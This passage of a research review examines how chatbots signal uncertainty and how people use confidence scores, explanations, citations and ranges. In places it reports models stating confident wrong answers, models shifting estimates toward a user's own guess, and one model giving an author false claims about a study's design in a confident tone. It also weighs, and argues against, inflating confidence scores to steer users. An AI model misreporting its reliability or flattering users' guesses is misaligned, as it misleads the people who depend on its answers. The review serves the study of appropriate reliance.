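Villavicencio and colleagues ran a similar study that showed uncertainty with numbers and colours instead of phrases. They gave 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before choosing between two options. The four groups of 48 differed only in how the answers showed uncertainty.

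| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Red shading on each doubtful word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the chatbot more often overall than people who saw no display, and this was the only detectable difference in agreement. They seem to have followed both right and wrong answers more often, by about the same amount, so their final accuracy was no different. None of the displays made people more accurate than having no display.

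The scores for reasoning steps appeared in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer. People who saw it clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page. But those people were no more accurate, and they were less confident in their own answers. One said there was no need to check because "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". People can mistake a detailed account of an answer's uncertainty for a sign that the answer has already been checked.

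These results are evidence against the displays that Villavicencio and colleagues built, but not against every possible display. The scores were often high on wrong answers, and the researchers kept them because current methods behave that way. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty. The shading was based on the probability the model assigned to each word, so a word could turn red because several synonyms would have fitted as well. The experiment therefore can't show whether people misused a good signal or sensibly got nothing from a poor one.

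Shading had nearly the opposite effect in Bo and colleagues' experiment with logic questions and jars, where it mostly made people rely less on both good and bad advice. On the jars, fewer people adopted GPT-4o's number outright when they saw either the shading or the notice to verify. Bo and colleagues warn that an intervention tested on one task may not work on another, and the two studies of shading support this. Shading didn't clearly make people better at telling good advice from bad in either study.

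### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, but nearly all give reasons, and many give links. Users can treat both as signs of how far to trust an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight two-choice questions with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

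The first three columns of figures below come from the experiment, with the third averaged over right and wrong answers. The last column is a projection for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would follow its answers at the same rates.

| The answer came with | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Correct overall | Correct if 90% of answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
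| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. One was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. They don't, because echidnas also lay eggs.)

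Explanations made people follow the chatbot more whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow wrong answers less often and right answers slightly more often, though the increase for right answers could be due to chance. The usual conclusion that sources are the better signal holds for a chatbot that is wrong half the time, but explanations do better once it is right more than about 75% of the time, because there are then many more right answers for people to accept. Which display looks best therefore depends on how often the researchers made the chatbot wrong, and in most of these experiments it was wrong far more often than a good chatbot is on ordinary questions.

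The projection is rough. People who saw mostly right answers would probably start following them more often, with or without an explanation, which would shrink the differences. The projection also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a hospital might reasonably prefer sources at any level of accuracy.

Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers contradicted the answer. One began with the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

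None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so for these questions a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. But Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in text that ChatGPT had produced, rather than adding them deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. The explanations were also short and needed no special knowledge, whereas a reader could easily miss a contradiction between two paragraphs of legal reasoning.

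In their review of such experiments, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue that sources help because they make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge. Consistent with this, people spent 1.39 minutes on wrong answers without an explanation when there were sources, and 0.89 minutes when there were none. Forty-five people wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when a source contradicted it.

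But people clicked on at least one source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Even so, when Theta was right and gave no explanation, their confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 with sources. Several said that links alone made an answer more credible, and one called their absence "a red flag".

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how much of this credibility depends on the sources being relevant. They had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people saw citations to the top web results for the answer, while others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

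People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random ones raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and 58% of those who saw citations never checked one across all ten questions.

When people checked the links, they tended to trust the answer less. This may be because doubtful people check more, or because checking reveals that a link has nothing to do with the question, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. It also measured only trust, so it does not show whether an irrelevant link would have led people to act on an answer.

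Together, the two studies suggest that a link can help people who open it and mislead those who don't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the links were real and on topic, and enough people opened them to reduce reliance on wrong answers. But if users don't open the links, an invented one will reassure them as much as a real one. Readers can treat a citation as weak evidence of accuracy if the system adds citations only when it has found support, but a citation is as uninformative as a permanent notice if the system adds them to every answer.

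### Leaving out the doubtful parts

If people make poor use of a warning about a doubtful claim, a designer might delete the claim instead. Do and Geyer mention an earlier study of shading in AI-written code, in which participants wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes". They tested the alternatives with 148 of their fellow employees at IBM.

Participants imagined they were journalists and read four AI-written biographies of little-known people. Each biography contained 34 factual claims on average, and human reviewers had found about 15 of them wrong. One group read the original text. Each of the other groups read a version that highlighted the wrong claims in orange, highlighted the correct claims in blue, replaced the wrong claims with "[..]", or made them vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Everyone could open the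 person's Wikipedia page. They then judged whether a statement from the original biography was correct.

| Version | Statements judged correctly | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 3.2 |
| Wrong claims highlighted | 66% | 3.2 |
| Correct claims highlighted | 78% | 3.3 |
| Wrong claims removed | 86% | 3.9 |
| Wrong claims made vague | 90% | 3.9 |

Removing or blurring the wrong claims produced better judgments than highlighting them, and more trust than any of the other versions. Neither produced detectably better judgments than the original text, but with around 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real gain.

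The test also favored deleting the wrong claims. Its statements came from the original biographies, so true ones still appeared in the shortened text and false ones did not, and people could do well by checking whether a statement was there. People who saw the wrong claims in orange had the same information in principle but made the most mistakes. They may have misread the highlighting or doubted it. They also opened the Wikipedia page less often than people who read the original text (37% against 58%), though that difference could be due to chance.

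The bigger problem is that Do and Geyer used labels from human reviewers, so deletion removed only false claims, whereas an automatic detector would make mistakes. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones, and everything it flags is deleted. In a biography with 15 false claims out of 34, it would delete 12 false claims and about four true ones, and the share of false claims would fall from 44% to about 17%. In a biography of the same length with one false claim, it would delete about seven true claims and have an 80% chance of deleting the false one. If the flagged claims were highlighted instead, readers could check them and keep the true ones.

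Making an uncertain claim vaguer loses less information. "The person moved to another country in the 1950s" is true whether the move was to Paris in 1950 or to Rome in 1953. A vaguer claim is more likely to be true, and a reader who wants the exact date can see that it is missing.

### Showing more confidence than is warranted

Showing accurate confidence may not lead to the best decisions. People tend to give good advice less weight than it deserves, so a system that overstates its confidence could bring them closer to the right weight.

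In the earlier example, where your estimates typically miss by 100 km, a source that typically misses by 50 km should get 80% of the weight. If you gave a chatbot that accurate only 48%, as people did with high-quality advisers, your typical error would be 57 km. If an inflated confidence score led you to give it 65%, your error would fall to 48 km, so the misleading score would make you more accurate.

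Inflating the score helps only while the chatbot is more accurate than you. If its typical error on another subject is 200 km, and the same inflated score moves you 65% of the way to its answer instead of 48%, your error rises from 109 km to 135 km. Your error would be 100 km if you ignored the chatbot. People who already weigh advice properly don't need the inflated score, and designers can't easily tell who they are.

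The stronger objection is that people use a confidence score to decide not only how far to revise their own answer, but also whether to check, how much to bet, and whether to warn someone else. A score adjusted to correct how far they revise will be wrong for the other decisions. Someone told that an answer is 95% certain when it is 80% certain may skip a check they would have wanted to make. If they later find out how often the system is wrong, they have a reason to discount its accurate scores too.

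The salting experiments include a milder version of the same idea. The computer's recommendation to salt gave no odds, so it sounded as firm when the chance of ice was 18% as when it was 50%. In a second experiment, with 169 students, those who got only the recommendation wrongly chose not to salt on 43% of the days near the threshold, compared with 52% for those who had only a temperature. The firm recommendation prompted some people to act on a small risk, but their decisions were no better overall. Explaining the 17% rule to them did not detectably improve their decisions or their trust.

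In the third experiment, students who got both the recommendation and the odds made clearly better decisions than students who got only a temperature. Those who saw the odds as days out of 100 also trusted the forecasts more. LeClerc did not include a group with only the odds or only the recommendation, so the experiment can't show what each contributed. It does show that a system can urge people to act on a small risk while telling them how small it is.

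## What should an uncertainty display tell someone who wants orientation?

Most confidence displays have not made people more accurate, perhaps because they leave out what people need to know. Someone who consults a source they doubt to get oriented has to decide which way to revise their own view and which answers to check, and a single confidence score can be accurate without helping with either decision.

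### Calibration is not enough

The chatbot in the earlier example, which attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any model can get a perfect score on expected calibration error, a common measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer.

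Suppose another chatbot also gets 70 of 100 answers right, but states 90% confidence in 60 of the 100 and 40% confidence in the rest. It gets 54 of the first group right and 16 of the second, so it is just as well calibrated. A user with time to check 40 answers can check the low-confidence ones and find 24 of the 30 mistakes, whereas checking 40 of the first chatbot's answers would find about 12.

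The second chatbot's confidence has *discrimination*. It scores about 79% on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, where 50% is chance. The first chatbot scores 50% because its answers all tie.

Discrimination isn't enough either. If the second chatbot assigned 99% to the first group and 95% to the second, it would still score 79%. A user who knew how to interpret its figures could check the right 40 answers, but someone who took them literally might check none.

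### Direction and detail

How confident a source should be also depends on the question. Suppose a chatbot estimates that moving to another flat would shorten your commute by 10 minutes, with a standard error of 8 minutes, meaning that such estimates are typically off by about 8 minutes. If its errors are normally distributed and you know nothing else, the move has an 89% chance of shortening your commute, but only a 20% chance of saving you between 8 and 12 minutes.

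A display with one confidence figure must leave out one of these. You may dismiss a good reason to look at the flat if it shows only the 20%, or plan your mornings around a 10-minute saving if it shows only the 89%. Someone with *directional trust* in the chatbot needs the 89%, since a small step toward a source helps whenever the source is right about direction more often than not.

The relevant figure also depends on the decision. If moving is worthwhile only when it saves at least 5 minutes, the chance of that is 73%. These figures assume that the chatbot's errors are random, with no consistent bias. If its estimates of savings are 8 minutes too high on average and nobody knows it, the chance of a shorter commute is 60%, not 89%.

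When people ask for a quantity, whether the answer is higher or lower than they thought depends on their own guess. Suppose the chatbot that put the distance between two cities at 2,100 km typically misses by 1,000 km. Taking its estimate at face value, a user who guessed 600 km can be 93% sure that the guess was too low, but a user who guessed 1,800 km can be only 62% sure. The chatbot can't show both percentages to everyone, but it can show an 80% range, which here would run from about 800 to 3,400 km. The first user's guess is below this range, so it is very probably too low. The second user's guess is well inside it, so that user learns little about whether it is too high or too low.

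### When an answer is worth checking

If you would otherwise act on an answer, it is worth checking when

chance of error × loss from acting on the error > cost of checking

If an error would cost $200 and a $5 check always catches errors, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2.5% (5 ÷ 200), meaning the answer is less than 97.5% likely to be right. If the check catches only half of the errors, the threshold rises to a 5% chance of error, because each check is worth half as much.

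The rule applies separately to direction and detail. Suppose moving would cost you $200 if the commute turned out to be longer. There is about an 11% chance of that, so an accurate check is worth up to $21. It is much more likely, at 80%, that the saving differs from 10 minutes by more than 2, but if that error would cost you less than about $6, a $5 check of the exact figure isn't worthwhile.

To apply the rule, a user has to know what is at stake and how much effort a check would take, and the source has to provide a chance of error that is accurate and varies from answer to answer.

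### Why models guess

The usual way of grading language models does little to reward expressions of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a chatbot for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, but some facts in it, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern the model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in the text, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

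Further training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Such tests also favour exact answers over approximate ones. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which can be the better answer for a reader and still earn nothing from a grader who requires an exact date.

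Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold *t* and subtract *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. This applies the earlier rule for acting on a doubtful answer to grading. They did not test whether this change to how developers grade models would help users.

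### How good models' stated confidence is

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

One set, LifeEval, comes close to testing direction against detail. The models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They guessed the age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the real chances from American life tables. On average, the models were overconfident at the 1-year margin, giving a 34.2% chance when the real one was 9.6%, and underconfident at the 20-year margin, giving 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

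This fault was much weaker in the five models that reason at length before answering. Across all the margins, they averaged 53.5% confidence when the real chance was 54.2%, while the other six averaged 66.5% when it was 52.8%. Models may have seen the life tables in training, so the reasoning models might do worse on less familiar quantities.

Discrimination varies more from model to model. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each. Their stated confidence scored from 50%, which is chance, for the small Gemma 3 1B to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects (75% on average) and least informative on formal reasoning and natural science (about 66%). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% on applied subjects and about 49% on natural science, so a user who had learned to rely on its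 confidence in applied subjects would have been misled in natural science.

A new model's score can improve because it makes fewer confident mistakes or because it is less confident in those it still makes. Cacioli separated the two by looking at questions that an older model had got confidently wrong. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident mistakes, so its users meet fewer errors, but its average confidence in its own new mistakes was 91. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's, but its confidence in the rest fell from 89 to 81, which gives its users a better chance of spotting them.

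On newer models, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports discrimination of 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with calibration errors of 7.6 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. Both models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than comparing ten answers to the same question did.

Models do worse on harder tests. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which only an eyewitness could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored 15 models by the squared gap between stated probability and result, so lower is better. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, though the two best scored 0.103, about the same as the single human volunteer (0.105).

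### What a confidence score can save

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six companies' models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. When the models had only the documents that held the answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90 and got 83% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers a confidence of at least 90 and got five of those wrong, compared with eight of the other 26.

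The checking rule lets us put a dollar value on this difference. The table gives the total cost of using Fable 5's 123 answers, including checks and losses from mistakes, if each check costs $5 and catches any error.

| Loss per mistake | Check nothing | Check everything | Check only answers below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $130 | $615 | $180 |
| $50 | $650 | $615 | $380 |
| $200 | $2,600 | $615 | $1,130 |

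The scores save money only when a mistake costs between about $16 and $97. If mistakes cost less than that, no answers are worth checking, and if they cost more, all of them are. At $50 per mistake, following GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would cost more than checking every answer. Its scores averaged 98.5, which suggests that no check is worthwhile, but its 21 mistakes would cost $1,050, while checking everything would cost $615.

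The figures are rough. Sánchez wrote the questions for a company's own audit and found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, so both models probably made fewer mistakes than the grader counted.

Rounding also makes scores less useful when the stakes are high. In Michael and colleagues' LifeEval test, 91% of the non-reasoning models' confidence figures and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5%. Someone with a 2.5% error threshold needs to tell 97% from 99%, which is impossible on a scale with no values between 95% and 100%.

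### Declining to answer

"I don't know" can be a useful confidence signal, because the user then knows to take that question elsewhere. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise a model for declining. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. When it didn't get a question right, it therefore gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Two versions of Gemini 4 did so about 4% of the time, and otherwise declined or gave a partial answer.

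A low share of wrong answers doesn't make a model knowledgeable. The tiny LFM3-1.7B came next, at 8%, probably because it declined most questions.

Subtracting one point for each mistake suits a user who will act on any answer that is at least 50% likely to be right. If each mistake subtracted 9 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108, or −29, so a user with that much to lose would do better to ignore it than to act on all its answers unchecked. The best balance between answering and declining depends on what is at stake for the user, and developers may shift a model's balance either way. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score.

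### Ranges

A range suits someone seeking orientation because it shows the scale of an answer and how far to trust the details. But models tend to make their ranges too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models to forecast quantities as ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained it 79.1% of the time, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%).

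Asking a model for more certainty may not widen its ranges enough. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small models that have since been replaced on questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% ranges, and 64% when they asked for 99%. More reasoning effort may not help either. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that models' 95% ranges for health statistics missed the true value far too often, and that extra reasoning effort made no detectable difference on average.

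Both studies largely corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. A developer collects questions with known answers, records how far each true answer fell outside the model's range, and then widens every new range by a margin that would have contained the desired share of the old answers. The new ranges are guaranteed to contain that share of true answers only if the new questions resemble the old ones. That assumption is reasonable for a tool that estimates building costs but doubtful for a chatbot that people ask about anything.

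A range that is too narrow misleads people less about whether their guess is too high or too low than about where the answer lies. Suppose a "90%" range contains the truth 79% of the time and the misses fall evenly on both sides. The truth then lies below the range about 10% of the time, instead of 5%, so a user whose guess is below the range can still be about 90% sure that the guess is too low. A user who relies on the range to contain the answer will be wrong about twice as often as they would expect.

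### Formats, tested and proposed

Evidence that a model can produce a signal is different from evidence that people use it well, and only some formats have both.

| Format | Tested on people? |
|---|---|
| Range around an estimate | The studies of models' ranges did not involve users |
| Separate confidence for direction and detail | Only in a related form, in weather forecasts |
| Flags on doubtful claims | Yes, with mixed results |
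| Vaguer answer in place of a doubtful detail | Yes, but people had identified the errors |
| Prompt to estimate before seeing the answer | Yes, with advice from other people |
| Evidence trail for each claim | Proposal |

The road-salting experiments come closest to testing directional confidence. Students made better decisions when they were told the chance of freezing, and that is a confidence about which side of a threshold the temperature will fall on. But every student cared about the same threshold, whereas a chatbot would have to ask which threshold matters to the user, or guess.

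A chatbot could also put direction and detail in one sentence, such as "Almost certainly more than 800 km, and perhaps around 2,100." Kalai and colleagues suggest something similar, a model that gives the most useful answer it can at a chosen level of confidence, which might be a season at 90% and a date at 20%. The wording would have to follow a better signal than the model's usual hedging. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that the confidence expressed in models' wording separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities they assign to words. It also describes a method, tested only on models, for rewriting answers to match the stronger signal.

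Asking people to estimate first gives them a guess to compare with the answer, which directional trust requires. But people seem to discount advice only when they already have an estimate of their own, so a prompt to estimate first should protect users from a source worse than they are and make them less accurate when the source is better.

If the chatbot sees the user's guess, it could reply "longer than that, with 93% confidence" before giving a number. But chatbots tend to adapt to the user, and an estimate that shifts toward the user's guess is no longer independent evidence about it. The software would need to lock in the chatbot's estimate before showing it the guess. This proposal has not been tested with users.

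Sánchez proposes "receipts", which link every statement in an answer to a passage that the reader can open and compare. He proposes them because Fable 5, while helping him with the paper, gave him accurate tables and three false statements about the study's design in the same confident tone. A single score for the whole answer could not have shown which parts to doubt. He did not test whether receipts help readers.

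The checking rule suggests that receipts could help more than better scores would. If a receipt cut the cost of a check from $5 to 50 cents, a user who stood to lose $50 per mistake could check all 123 of Fable 5's answers for about $62, instead of spending $380 using its confidence scores. The saving depends on people opening the passages, and in experiments with ordinary links, most people did not open them.
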